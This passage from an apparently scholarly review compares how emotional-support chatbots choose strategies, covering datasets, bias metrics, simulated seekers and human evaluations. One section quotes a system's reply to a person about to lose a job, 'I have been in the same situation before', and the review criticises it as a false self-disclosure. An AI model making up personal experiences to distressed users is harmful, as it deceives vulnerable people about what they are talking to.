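| CADSS (2026) | 46.26% |

The table's large jump in 2022 is poor evidence of a better design, because the figure for the 2021 model is suspiciously low. A program that always chose Question would beat it, and in Chen and colleagues' rerun the same model did about as well as MISC, though the two tests used different settings.

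MISC also gains little on another measure, macro-F1. The F1 score for each strategy combines how often the model is right when it predicts that strategy with the share of real cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all eight strategies, so a rare strategy such as Information counts as much as Question. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, the 2021 model scores 19.23 and MISC 19.89. KEMI scores 24.66, which looks like a real improvement.

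People who talked to the systems did not favour the one with higher accuracy either. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators play seekers in 100 ESConv scenarios and compare TransESC with older systems. The annotators preferred TransESC to the 2021 model in 51.7% of comparisons and the 2021 model in 26.0%. They preferred TransESC to MISC in 64.0% and MISC in 17.7%. MISC therefore seemed to do worse than the 2021 model, although its accuracy in the same paper was almost twice as high. Zhao and colleagues withheld the seeker's description from all three models, which may have hurt MISC most because it normally relies on that description.

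A more basic problem is that trained supporters can disagree about which strategy to use, but ESConv records only one supporter's choice, which is then treated as the correct answer. Suppose 100 trained supporters read the same conversation, and 40 would ask a question, 35 would reflect the seeker's feelings and 25 would offer reassurance. The best possible model would always predict Question here and be right 40% of the time. A model that reflected feelings would score lower, though 35 of the supporters would have done the same. Finding out how close 46% is to the highest achievable score would require asking several supporters to choose independently at the same points.

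Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the strategy choices recorded in a dataset limit how well a system can score at predicting them. CADSS scored 80.98% on their own dataset, CPsDD, but 46.26% on ESConv. CPsDD consists of about 68,000 Chinese dialogues, nearly all written by a language model that followed strategy sequences from GPT-4o. These sequences are probably more regular, and so easier to predict, than the choices of the hundreds of crowdworkers who wrote ESConv. CPsDD is also about fifty times larger, which must account for some of the difference.

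A mismatch with the crowdworkers' choice may even be an improvement, because the practitioners who reviewed ESConv often criticised its suggestions. A model that gave no advice at those points would lose accuracy. GPT-4o's low score therefore shows that it behaves differently from the crowdworkers, but not that it supports people less well.

### Reasoning before the choice

By 2025, researchers were building on large language models that could already write fluent, sympathetic replies. Many researchers began having the model write out its reasoning before it chose a strategy, and stopped designing new ways to encode the conversation.

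*FiSMiness* treats each turn as a finite-state machine that moves through a fixed sequence of states. The first state contains the conversation and the seeker's latest message. The model adds the seeker's emotion, then a strategy, then the reply, and each step can use everything before it. When the seeker answers, the cycle starts again. One 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, fine-tuned on ESConv, carries out all three steps.

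FiSMiness matched human strategy choices only slightly better than the same Llama model with ordinary training on ESConv, with a macro-F1 of 23.7 against 23.2. But its preference bias, which measures how strongly a model favours some strategies regardless of context, was 0.40, compared with 0.78 for the ordinarily trained model. Interns recruited by the researchers rated FiSMiness 3.9 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 2.9 for the ordinarily trained model, 3.5 for GPT-4o and 3.3 for the original human replies. The interns were not ideal judges, because they came from inside the organisation and had to imagine how a seeker would feel.

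One comparison in the paper is also relevant to the problem of the single recorded choice. One version of the system used the emotion and strategy labels from ESConv, and another generated its own. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the replies based on the model's own labels in 53% of cases and those based on the human labels in 40%. This supports the idea that the human's label is often not the best one. But the researchers instructed the judge to give the most weight to how well a reply followed its strategy, so the result may partly reflect that a model can more easily follow a strategy it generated itself.

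FiSMiness cannot look ahead, which the paper lists as a limitation. Its reasoning also goes directly from an emotion to a strategy, without stating a purpose.

Zhang and colleagues built *IntentionESC* around the supporter's purpose. They argued that a supporter who wants to solve a problem quickly will choose different moves from one who wants the seeker to feel understood, even if both notice the same distress. They adapted a list of therapists' intentions that Hill had helped to compile, keeping 12, such as clarifying and giving hope. Like Liu and colleagues, they left out "challenge", but they brought back encouraging insight as a possible aim, which a supporter pursues mainly by asking open questions about the seeker's thoughts.

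For each turn, the model first describes the seeker's problem, feelings and needs, and the relationship between the two speakers. It then states an intention, chooses a strategy that serves it, and writes the reply. In one example, a seeker's partner has ignored them for two weeks after an argument. The model chooses to help the seeker understand the partner's behaviour, and asks what might have caused it. The human supporter instead restated the situation and asked whether the restatement was correct.

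The training data came from ESConv, which does not record what supporters intended, so Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to add intentions. For each message, GPT-4 received the strategy the supporter had used and a list of intentions that could lead to it, and then wrote a plausible intention. Because GPT-4 worked backwards from the strategy to a reason for it, a model trained on this data learns to give sensible reasons for what crowdworkers did, which may not be the reasons they had.

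Zhang and colleagues compared IntentionESC, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with BlenderBot and ESCoT, an earlier model that also reasons in steps. GPT-4 played the seeker in 30 situations, and three professional annotators ranked the resulting conversations from best to worst. Equally good systems would each have an average rank of about 2. Overall, IntentionESC averaged 1.89, BlenderBot 2.04 and ESCoT 2.07, but the annotators agreed only weakly on this ranking (kappa 0.27). They agreed more on single replies, where IntentionESC's average rank was about 0.13 better than ESCoT's for both empathy and informativeness.

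In a further experiment, more reasoning did not automatically help. Zhang and colleagues compared the full chain with a version of the same model that chose a strategy and replied directly, and the direct version ranked better for empathy (2.72 against 3.29, where lower is better). They found that the model inferred intentions well but struggled to turn them into suitable strategies and replies. After they added training examples with only the strategy and the reply, the empathy rank improved to 2.60. When they later checked each step separately, the weak point was the reply, which did not always carry out the chosen strategy.

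*MultiAgentESC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids training. Several language-model agents analyse the dialogue, discuss which strategy to use and then write the reply. The system doesn't need to imitate the supporters in ESConv, but its choice of strategy depends on the agents' own judgement of what helps.

### Learning from a simulated seeker

Imitation can only teach a model to do what the crowdworkers did. To learn which strategies work, a system needs to try them and see how somebody reacts. Researchers use reinforcement learning for this, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that received higher rewards. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this to ESC with Supporter, a model they rewarded for eliciting positive emotion and staying coherent. Because researchers cannot easily let an untrained system experiment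 on distressed people, more recent systems use a large language model to play the seeker.

*ESCA* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) combines a simulated seeker with a planner that chooses the strategy. The planner receives the conversation and four facts about the seeker: how intense their emotion is, how much they trust the supporter, what kind of message they have just sent, and how ready they are to make a change. It weighs the four according to the context, computes a probability for each strategy and picks the most probable one. If the woman whose shifts were reduced is very upset and does not yet trust the system, it should reassure her. Once she trusts it and is preparing to act, it should make suggestions.

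ESConv did not include most of these facts, so Li and colleagues had three language models label the dataset and took a majority vote. Agreement was moderate on emotion and readiness but much lower on trust (a kappa of 0.33). Trust is the only label that describes a relationship, and the text of a single chat may not contain enough evidence to judge it.

ESCA's planner learns only by imitating the strategies in ESConv. Reinforcement learning trains a separate component, which turns the chosen strategy into a soft prompt, a set of learned numbers that steers the language model's wording. During this training, Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, plays the seeker and gives each reply 1 point if it carries out the strategy well, 0.5 if it does so poorly and 0 if it ignores the strategy. The system therefore learns to express a strategy more clearly, but not to choose a better one.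 Li and colleagues leave training the planner with reinforcement learning to future work.

The researchers then measured how often each system achieved the goal of the conversation within ten turns. ESCA succeeded 47.4% of the time, compared with 32.3% for DPDP, the best competing planner. Removing reinforcement learning lowered ESCA's success rate by about three points, to 44.6%, and also removing the facts about the seeker lowered it by about seven more, to 37.3%.

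These percentages depend heavily on Llama 3.3, which played the seeker during training and also judged whether a conversation had succeeded. Li and colleagues' sample dialogue suggests that this simulated seeker is easy to please. The seeker's friends have shamed them for not giving more to charity, and the supporter's first reply is that criticism can be stressful, especially from someone you respect. The seeker answers, "Just hearing you acknowledge that makes me feel a bit better." Some people would respond this way, but many would expect the system to ask them something first.

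Human judges saw a smaller advantage. Three annotators compared replies in 100 test conversations, with a fourth to settle disagreements. Overall, they preferred ESCA to D2RCU, a 2024 system, by 50% to 44%, but to COOPER by 70% to 18%. One reply that Li and colleagues present as especially empathetic, to a person about to lose their job, reads "I have been in the same situation before". The 2021 model made the same kind of false self-disclosure. A planner that learns from ESConv will keep choosing self-disclosure, because human supporters used it honestly and often.

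The Affective Flow model does use simulated conversations to learn which strategy to choose. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) present it in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*. They started from 1,000 conversations in another support dataset, ExTES, and 500 in ESConv, and let the system explore alternative ways in which each could continue:

1. The system picks a strategy, favouring those that have worked well so far and those it has rarely tried.
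2. One language model writes a supporter's reply that carries out the strategy, and another writes the seeker's answer.
3. A third model scores the supporter's reply from 1 to 5 for empathy, information, naturalness and how well the strategy suits the moment.
4. The system continues the conversation for up to three more turns, averages the scores and uses the result to update its estimate of every strategy that led there. If the seeker walks out early, the result is zero.

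The reward for a single reply is (0.1E + 0.1I + 0.1H + 0.2S) / 2.5, where E, I, H and S are the four scores in the order above. The strategy score, S, has twice the weight of each of the others. A reply with scores of 4, 3, 4 and 5 gets a reward of 0.84 out of a possible 1.

The next step is to turn these estimates into a rule for choosing. Zou and colleagues borrowed the idea of flow, which works like water dividing among branching pipes. In the ideal case, the probability of choosing strategy a in state s is

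π(a | s) = (total reward of all endings reachable after a) / (total reward of all endings reachable from s)

If the endings that follow a question have a total reward of 2.4 and those that follow a suggestion have a total of 1.6, the system should ask a question with probability 0.6 and make a suggestion with probability 0.4. If it only maximised reward, it would always ask the question. Choosing in proportion to reward keeps several good strategies in use. It also gives credit to early moves whose benefits come later, such as a plain question that brings little reward at first but uncovers what is really worrying the seeker.

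During a real conversation, Affective Flow simulates a few possible continuations, uses the first strategy from the most promising one, and repeats the process after the seeker replies. MultiESC is based on the same idea, but it estimates the seeker's feedback instead of writing out the possible continuations.

On the held-out conversations from ESConv, Affective Flow reached an accuracy of 65.1%, against 58.4% for GPT-4o. This is not comparable with the 46% that CADSS achieved, because Zou and colleagues used a different list of eight strategies, without self-disclosure, and extended the test conversations with the same kind of simulation as the training data. These differences matter a lot, since GPT-4o scored only 23.7% in Shi and colleagues' test on ESConv.

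The human evaluation is more informative. Five annotators with training or experience in counselling compared anonymous replies in 100 conversations. Overall, they preferred Affective Flow to GPT-4o in 48.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 16.3%, with no clear preference in the rest. GPT-5.2, judging by the same criteria, gave almost identical results. Affective Flow clearly beat a strong general-purpose model, although GPT-4o was already old by 2026. The annotators were still reading someone else's conversation, as the raters of empathetic replies had done in 2018.

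Zou and colleagues had three different models score the same dialogues to check whether the system had merely learned to score well with one of them. All three sets of scores followed similar trends from turn to turn, which makes that explanation less likely. They also proved that the system becomes less likely to misrank two strategies as it runs more simulated conversations. However, the simulated seeker and the scoring model determine which ranking counts as correct, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not establish whether the reward is valid outside the simulation. If the simulated seeker responds to advice more readily than real people do, further training will make the system more confident in giving advice too early.

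## Why language models overuse a few strategies

A large language model can write a kind and fluent reply without training on ESConv, so a developer might leave out the planner and let the model choose its own strategies. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* with eight models, including ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2. They gave each model the definitions of the eight strategies, the seeker's pre-chat survey and part of an ESConv conversation, then asked it to name a strategy and write the next message.

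In a first trial on 4,833 points in the conversations, ChatGPT chose Affirmation and Reassurance 64.0% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 60.0% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the human supporters. Both models chose Question only 1.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the humans. ChatGPT would probably have told the woman whose shifts were cut that she was strong and would get through this, without first asking how many hours she had lost.

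ChatGPT picked the human's strategy 20.5% of the time and GPT-4 22.1%. A program that always chose reassurance would have scored 17.9%.

### Proficiency, preference and preference bias

Kang and colleagues proposed three measures. One of them, proficiency, is the macro-F1 score for matching the human's strategy, multiplied by 100. Choosing strategies at random scores about 12.

Preference comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank competitors from the results of their matches. Here the competitors are the eight strategies, and one strategy beats another when the model uses it in the other's place. If the human supporter asked a question and the model offered reassurance, reassurance has beaten Question. Each strategy i has a strength pᵢ, and the chance that it beats strategy j is

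P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

To estimate the strengths, Kang and colleagues set them all to 1 and then updated them 20 times with this rule:

new pᵢ = [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] / [Σⱼ wⱼᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of times the model chose strategy i where the human had used j. At the end, the eight strengths were rescaled to add up to 8, so a strength of 1 is neutral.

Suppose a model has only two strategies, and it offers reassurance 80 times where the human asked a question and asks a question 20 times where the human offered reassurance. Its preference for reassurance is then four times its preference for questions, which gives scores of 1.6 and 0.4 if the two must add up to 2. Correct choices cancel out of the calculation, so the scores depend only on how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

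Preference bias is the standard deviation of the eight strengths:

B = √[Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1)² / 8]

If one strategy has a strength of 4.5 and the other seven have 0.5 each, the squared differences from 1 add up to 12.25 + 7 × 0.25 = 14. Dividing by 8 gives 1.75, and the square root of that, about 1.32, is the bias. ChatGPT was close to this, with a strength of 4.49 for Affirmation and Reassurance and a bias of 1.38.

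With eight strategies, the bias is at most √7 (about 2.65), when one strategy has all 8 points. A program can have a low bias and still be a poor supporter. For example, one that ignored the conversation and picked strategies at random, in the proportions humans use them, would have a bias of about 0 and a proficiency of about 12.5.

### Self-correction and a separate planner

Kang and colleagues then tried to make ChatGPT choose better strategies by having it reconsider its own replies and by giving it outside help. In the table, an unsatisfactory reply is one that human raters scored below 3 out of 5.

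| How ChatGPT chose its strategy | Proficiency | Preference bias | Unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 13.50 | 1.38 | 16.7% |
| Rewrote its first reply | 13.40 | 1.60 | 21.2% |
| Criticised its first reply, then rewrote it | 12.37 | 1.53 | 17.4% |
| Described the seeker's state first | 9.55 | 1.56 | not reported |
| Received inferences from COMET | 12.78 | 0.95 | not reported |
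| Saw four examples | 16.91 | 0.82 | not reported |
| Followed a separate planner | 21.09 | 0.36 | 8.0% |
| Received the human supporter's strategy | not applicable | not applicable | 3.8% |

Self-correction made the bias worse. When the researchers repeated the rewriting several times, ChatGPT moved further towards the strategies it already favoured. They compared this to the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis, which holds that prejudice between groups falls when their members meet, and concluded that a model needs outside contact to lose its bias. The analogy is loose. They had told ChatGPT to add emotional support when it rewrote a reply, and a model that treats support as reassurance will respond with more reassurance.

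Kang and colleagues trained the planner, a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters, only to name the next strategy, using ESConv. ChatGPT then wrote a reply with that strategy. This let them improve the choice of strategy without retraining ChatGPT, which outsiders could not modify.

The planner's scores reveal little about ChatGPT's own preferences, because ChatGPT no longer chose the strategies. When the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model followed the same planner, it had exactly the same proficiency and bias scores as ChatGPT, 21.09 and 0.36. Kang and colleagues had also balanced the planner's training data so that each strategy appeared equally often, which must account for some of its low bias. ChatGPT also did not always follow the planner's choice. In one case the planner chose Information, but ChatGPT's reply gave none.

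Four psychologists helped define a satisfactory reply as one that the seeker can accept without discomfort, that helps improve their mood, and that takes account of their state. Three crowdworkers rated replies in 100 sampled conversations, and the share of unsatisfactory replies fell from 16.7% to 8.0% with the planner. This is the best evidence that the choice of strategy matters, although average scores changed much less. In a related test, ChatGPT averaged 3.94 with no strategy, 3.92 with a random one, 4.00 with its own choice and 4.06 with the human's. A well-chosen strategy seems to prevent some bad replies without making the typical reply much better.

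One result fits poorly with the idea that bias makes replies worse. In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred the planner version to plain ChatGPT by 61.1% to 25.0%. But they also preferred the version that criticised and rewrote its own reply, by 50.5% to 24.5%, although it had lower proficiency and higher bias than plain ChatGPT. The raters must have been responding to something besides the strategy, perhaps a fuller or more careful reply.

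### The same measures on newer models

Other researchers soon adopted these measures. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied them to LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on Kang's test set.

| Model and training | Proficiency | Preference bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 8.13 | 2.22 |
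| Qwen2.5, untrained, with two examples | 12.41 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary training on ESConv | 22.10 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5, Zhou and colleagues' method | 26.16 | 1.12 |
| LLaMA 3.1, untrained | 7.59 | 2.34 |
| LLaMA 3.1, untrained, with two examples | 12.61 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA 3.1, ordinary training on ESConv | 21.79 | 1.30 |
| LLaMA 3.1, Zhou and colleagues' method | 24.27 | 1.03 |

Without examples, both models did worse than random choice, and their bias was close to the maximum. A closer comparison with 2023 is between LLaMA 3.1 and the small LLaMA 2, which Kang and colleagues also gave two examples. LLaMA 3.1 did no better than the older model, which scored 13.73 with a bias of 0.77.

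Self-correction, in which the model criticises its reply and then rewrites it, lowered the bias this time, from 2.22 to 1.16 for Qwen2.5 and from 2.34 to 1.36 for LLaMA 3.1. Zhou and colleagues noted that this differed from the earlier result. One likely reason is that both models' bias started so near the maximum that almost any second attempt would spread their choices across more strategies.

Zhou and colleagues attributed the bias to what a model learned before emotional support training. They argued that a model falls back on familiar strategies in situations where its knowledge is weak. To find those situations, they had each model answer each conversation ten times and counted how often it chose the human's strategy. A conversation was "highly known" if all ten answers used that strategy, "unknown" if none did and "weakly known" otherwise.

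They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on these categories. Suppose a model replies to the woman's first message with a question six times and a reflection of her feelings four times, and the human supporter had asked a question. The share of matches, c, is 0.6. The variety of the answers, e, is their entropy:

e = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

The maximum entropy for eight strategies is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. For a known or weakly known conversation, the reward is c + (1 − e / ln 8), which here is 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28, so settling on one answer increases the reward. For an unknown conversation, the reward is c + e / ln 8, so trying more strategies increases it. A small penalty also keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

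Three annotators compared replies from models trained with the new method and from the same models trained with reinforcement learning that simply rewarded correct choices. On 50 conversations, they found the new method's replies more satisfying in 41.3% of cases and the other's in 24.7%. For Qwen2.5, the two methods had nearly the same proficiency (26.16 and 26.26), but the new method had lower bias (1.12 versus 1.73). This is some evidence that lower bias itself helps.

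The explanation is less convincing than the method, because the scheme counts a conversation as known if the model agrees with one crowdworker. Some of the unknown conversations may be ones where the crowdworker did something unusual.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* that ordinary training can make the bias much worse. They used ExTES, a dataset that ChatGPT generated, and merged its 16 strategies into eight. Training LLaMA 3.1 to copy the recorded strategy and reply raised its bias from 1.18 to 2.65, the maximum, while its proficiency stayed around 30.

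These two numbers look contradictory because a model that always chose one strategy could not score above 12.5. The Bradley-Terry model may explain how both can be true. If a language model sometimes uses reassurance when another strategy was right, but never misses a case where reassurance was right, reassurance has some wins and no losses, and its estimated strength keeps growing however few the wins are. A very high bias may therefore come from a few mistakes that all favor one strategy.

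Zhao and colleagues argued that copying teaches a model which strategy to use but not why the others would be worse. So they searched through simulated continuations of 100 conversations, much as Affective Flow does, and collected pairs of better and worse strategies for the same moment. Training on these pairs lowered LLaMA 3.1's bias to 1.11 and raised its proficiency to as much as 34.51. The bias of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 1.33 to 1.23 in one training set-up but rose to 1.54 in another.

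*DecoupledESC* (2025) found the same preferences in four random subsets, so the bias is unlikely to be an accident of the test sample. The measured strength of the bias still depends heavily on the prompt, the training and the list of strategies. Zhou and colleagues kept all 16 strategies when they tested on ExTES, which raises the maximum bias score from 2.65 to √15, or 3.87. Their untrained models scored 3.85 and 3.87, but these figures are not comparable with results on ESConv.

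### How predictable a supporter's choice is

Even the planner that halved the number of unsatisfactory replies had a proficiency of only 21 out of 100. Kang and colleagues trained four planners, and the results suggest that the models were not the main obstacle, since more capable ones scored only slightly higher. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, scored 21.01, while LLaMA 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, scored 21.10 and 21.89.

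The same kind of model does far better on other data. After Zhou and colleagues' training, Qwen2.5 scored 26.16 on ESConv and 47.51 on ExTES, although ExTES has twice as many strategies. Like CPsDD, ExTES was generated by a language model, which probably makes its strategy choices easier to predict.

*PoKE* (2022) had already allowed for more than one reasonable strategy at the same stage of a conversation by modelling a distribution over strategies. *EmoDynamiX* (2024), which describes another separate strategy predictor, defends F1 scores on the grounds that human evaluators had validated the labels. That validation gives only limited support, because reviewers of ESConv judged whether a label described the message a supporter had written, and a message can be correctly labelled a question even when reassurance would have been just as good.

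Some newer tests allow for more than one reasonable strategy. In *RESCUE-BENCH* (2026), which covers support conversations with several participants, a model ranks three strategies. It earns 1 point if the recorded strategy is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and nothing otherwise. A model that ranked Question second for the woman's message, behind Reflection of Feelings, would get half a point rather than the zero it would get under the older scoring. Ranking still treats one recorded choice as the best answer, but it penalizes a reasonable alternative less. *HEART* (2026) marks each of 15 strategies as present or absent, so one reply can count for several.

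### Turns with several strategies

Another problem with single-label scoring is that the ESConv supporters often used several strategies in one turn. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,525 such turns among 13,767. A later study's 17.7% figure comes from a slightly different count, 2,717 of 15,325 turns. Most of these turns combine two strategies, and only 34 combine more than three.

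Suppose a supporter answers the woman with "You sound frightened about the rent" and then "How many hours have you lost?" The usual test treats these as two separate predictions. The model is first given her message and must predict Reflection of Feelings. It is then given her message and the reflection, and must predict Question, although she has not replied yet.

A chatbot in use never faces the second problem, because it writes one reply and then waits. The prompts researchers typically used did not tell it to write only part of a reply. If a model wrote both sentences at once and labelled the whole reply Question, it would fail the first problem even though the woman would get the same reply the human gave her.

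Bai and colleagues therefore redefined the task. The conversation so far must end with a message from the seeker, and the system must produce the supporter's whole turn, as a sequence of strategies with a message for each. They scored the sequence in two ways. The exact match rate is the share of turns in which the whole sequence is the same as the human's. The Levenshtein ratio gives partial credit:

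LR = 1 − (number of edits needed) / (length of the longer sequence)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one strategy. If the human used Reflection of Feelings and Question, and the model used the same two followed by Providing Suggestions, the sequences differ by one edit. The longer sequence has three strategies, so the ratio is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67, while the exact-match score is 0.

In one study, researchers built three small systems on BlenderBot and compared them with large language models, whose instructions allowed one or more strategies per reply. Six native speakers with a background in psychology then rated replies to 25 conversations on a scale of 1 to 7.

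| Source of the reply | Exact match with the human's strategies | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.05% | 5.60 |
| GPT-4o | 9.25% | 5.28 |
| BlenderBot, predicts a strategy for every word | 2.21% | 4.44 |
| Human supporter | reference | 4.42 |
| BlenderBot, predicts the whole sequence at once | 11.23% | 4.12 |
| BlenderBot, plans message by message | 19.11% | 3.80 |

The system that best matched the human supporters' strategies got the worst rating, and the two large models were rated higher than the human supporters by a statistically significant margin. Across the five systems, the rank correlation between exact match and rating is −0.7. Five systems are too few to prove that matching is harmful, but a useful measure of support should not correlate negatively with ratings.

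Bai and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had blamed the models for a fault in the task. They acknowledge limits in their evidence. The raters read isolated replies and said they tended to favour long, comprehensive ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote replies about twice as long as those of the BlenderBot systems, so length may explain part of their lead.

When the large models could combine strategies, they spread their choices more widely. Most of them often used reassurance, reflection, questions and suggestions, and no single strategy dominated. DeepSeek-R1 asked questions and made suggestions more often than the human supporters did. It also used more strategies per reply, which gave it more chances to include each one.

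*Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* examines whether combining strategies improves support. It compares two ways of training the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1. In All-in-One, the model writes every strategy and its message in one pass. In One-by-One, it writes a single strategy and message, then a signal to stop or continue, up to three times.

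They also taught the models to reason about the seeker's situation, interpretation of it and emotion, and to plan their support, before answering. Four larger models wrote the training examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded sequences close to the human's, as measured by the Levenshtein ratio. In tests of whole conversations, GPT-5 played the seeker for up to ten turns and judged whether the seeker's distress had eased enough to count as a success.

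| LLaMA 3.1 system | Exact match | Simulated success | Average human rank (1 is best, 3 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy per turn | 25.21% | 13.85% | 2.34 |
| All-in-One | 23.61% | 17.69% | not tested |
| One-by-One | 24.99% | 16.15% | not tested |
| All-in-One with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 29.97% | 34.62% | 1.66 |
| One-by-One with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 33.53% | 40.00% | 2.00 |

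Allowing several strategies per turn did little on its own. Exact matches fell slightly, and the number of successful test conversations rose from 18 of 130 to 23 with All-in-One and 21 with One-by-One. Nearly all the improvement came with reasoning and reinforcement learning. The team did not add these to the system that uses one strategy per turn, so the results don't show that combining strategies caused the jump to 40%.

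The three professional annotators who ranked 50 conversations preferred All-in-One to One-by-One, although One-by-One did better on both automatic measures. Here too, people preferred the method that matched the crowdworkers' labels less closely.

Even after training, the models combined strategies in at most 8.4% of their turns, compared with 18.9% of human turns in the test set. When a human turn combined strategies, the best system reproduced the same sequence 13.4% of the time. Single-strategy turns dominate the training data, so a model trained on it will tend to stop after one strategy.

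GPT-5, which the team prompted without training, matched the human's sequence in 0.67% of turns, or about 16 of 2,389. Neither GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 nor a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters had any successes with the simulated seeker. This is hard to reconcile with the high ratings that Bai and colleagues' raters gave DeepSeek-R1. A model could write good single replies and still make little progress over ten turns, but the annotators did not rank conversations with these larger models, so the study cannot show whether people would agree with GPT-5's assessment.

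### Poor choices or a poor test

The low proficiency scores are weak evidence that models choose strategies badly, because several strategies often suit the same moment, the usual test splits a supporter's turn into pieces, and people tend not to prefer the systems that match the labels best. Kang and colleagues concluded that existing language models could not become good emotional supporters on their own, but a single-label test is not enough to support that conclusion.

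The evidence of overuse is stronger. Any one mismatch may occur because several strategies would have worked at that moment, but that does not easily explain why a model would choose reassurance almost two-thirds of the time and Question about once in 70 turns. Part of that gap may come from the format, which allows only one label for a reply that reassures and then asks something.

A measure that needs no correct answer avoids this difficulty. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, labelled every sentence of a reply with one of ten supportive moves. They then calculated how often a move in one reply came back in the next:

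stickiness = P(move in this reply | move in the previous reply)

Stickiness was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in real conversations with users. The models asked questions in 25% to 34% of their turns, compared with 42% for the humans, and gave advice in 64% to 89%. Kang's models overused reassurance and Zhan's overused advice, so the overused strategy varies with the setting, but in both cases the models relied on a few strategies and asked too few questions.

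The human conversations came from a separate study, and people who write to a chatbot may want advice more often than people who talk to a person, which could explain some of the gap. All three models are also old, and newer assistants may behave differently.

Whether the repetition does harm depends on how long the conversation lasts. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, found that one template of moves fitted 83% to 90% of model replies to posts by people seeking support, yet readers rated the models' replies as more empathic than human ones. A reader who sees only one reply cannot notice the pattern. In the longer conversations that Zhan and colleagues studied, stickiness had a modest negative correlation (−0.29) with willingness to talk to the system again.

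Zhan and colleagues also trained small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using one reward for empathy and another for differing from the previous reply. Repetition fell by 26% in the larger model, and empathy scores rose by about 25% on average across the two. These results suggest that a model can learn to vary its moves without copying crowdworkers' choices of strategy. However, an AI judge gave the empathy scores, so they do not show that a distressed person would feel better supported.

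## Simulated seekers and synthetic support conversations

ESCA and Affective Flow learned from language models that played the seekers. Researchers now also use models to write whole training conversations and to test finished systems, mainly because hiring people is expensive. The 2021 version of ESConv covered only five problems, even with hundreds of paid workers. Real counselling transcripts might be better material, but they are private and services rarely release them.

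A developer testing ten versions of a chatbot can hardly ask distressed people to try them all, and different people would bring different problems and moods. A simulated seeker costs little and can present the same problem to each version.

### Conversations with a single author

In *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023) described how they made ExTES, a dataset of 11,177 emotional support conversations. They gathered 87 seed dialogues, mostly from existing datasets such as ESConv, corrected them by hand and labelled the strategies. They then gave ChatGPT these examples and one of 36 situations, such as the loss of a pet or a move to a new country, and had it write both sides of a new conversation with a strategy for each supporter reply. The first thousand conversations replaced the seeds as examples for later rounds. Reviewers had to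 correct fewer than one conversation in ten, and the calls to ChatGPT cost about $210.

ExTES has 16 strategies. Two of them, offering a different perspective and reframing negative thoughts, restore some of the insight work that ESConv's designers left out, but there is no label for self-disclosure. ChatGPT also used strategies in very different proportions from ESConv's crowdworkers. Emotional validation, affirmation and reflective statements make up just over half of all ExTES labels. Clarification, the label closest to ESConv's Question, makes up 2.9%, while Question accounts for about 21% of supporter messages in ESConv. Some replies with other labels probably also contain questions, since ChatGPT gave most replies only one label. Even so, a small model trained on ExTES is likely to reassure people far more often than it asks them anything, as Kang and colleagues found ChatGPT did.

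Fifty students each discussed the same emotional problem with three small models and compared them. Overall, they preferred the model trained on ExTES to the one trained on ESConv by 51% to 21%. They also preferred the ExTES model trained with strategy labels to the one trained without them, by 42% to 14%, but said the model trained without labels comforted them better, by 47% to 25%. In the 2021 test on ESConv, comforting was the only skill that strategy labels improved by a statistically significant amount, so the benefit of labels was not consistent across datasets.

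In *Self-chats from Large Language Models Make Small Emotional Support Chatbot Better*, the published version of this work, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2024) also taught a model that several replies can suit the same moment. They removed one supporter reply from a conversation and had ChatGPT write several different replacements. Raters scored a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these extra replies 2.48 out of 3 overall, compared with 2.33 for the same model trained without them and 2.40 for ChatGPT. The differences are small, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately.

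The evidence for the quality of the conversations themselves is harder to interpret. In the 2024 paper, annotators rated ExTES slightly above ESConv for helpfulness (2.61 against 2.48 out of 3) and slightly below it for understanding (2.52 against 2.64). The 2023 version presents the same scores as a comparison between ExTES and its own seed dialogues, rated by a different group of annotators.

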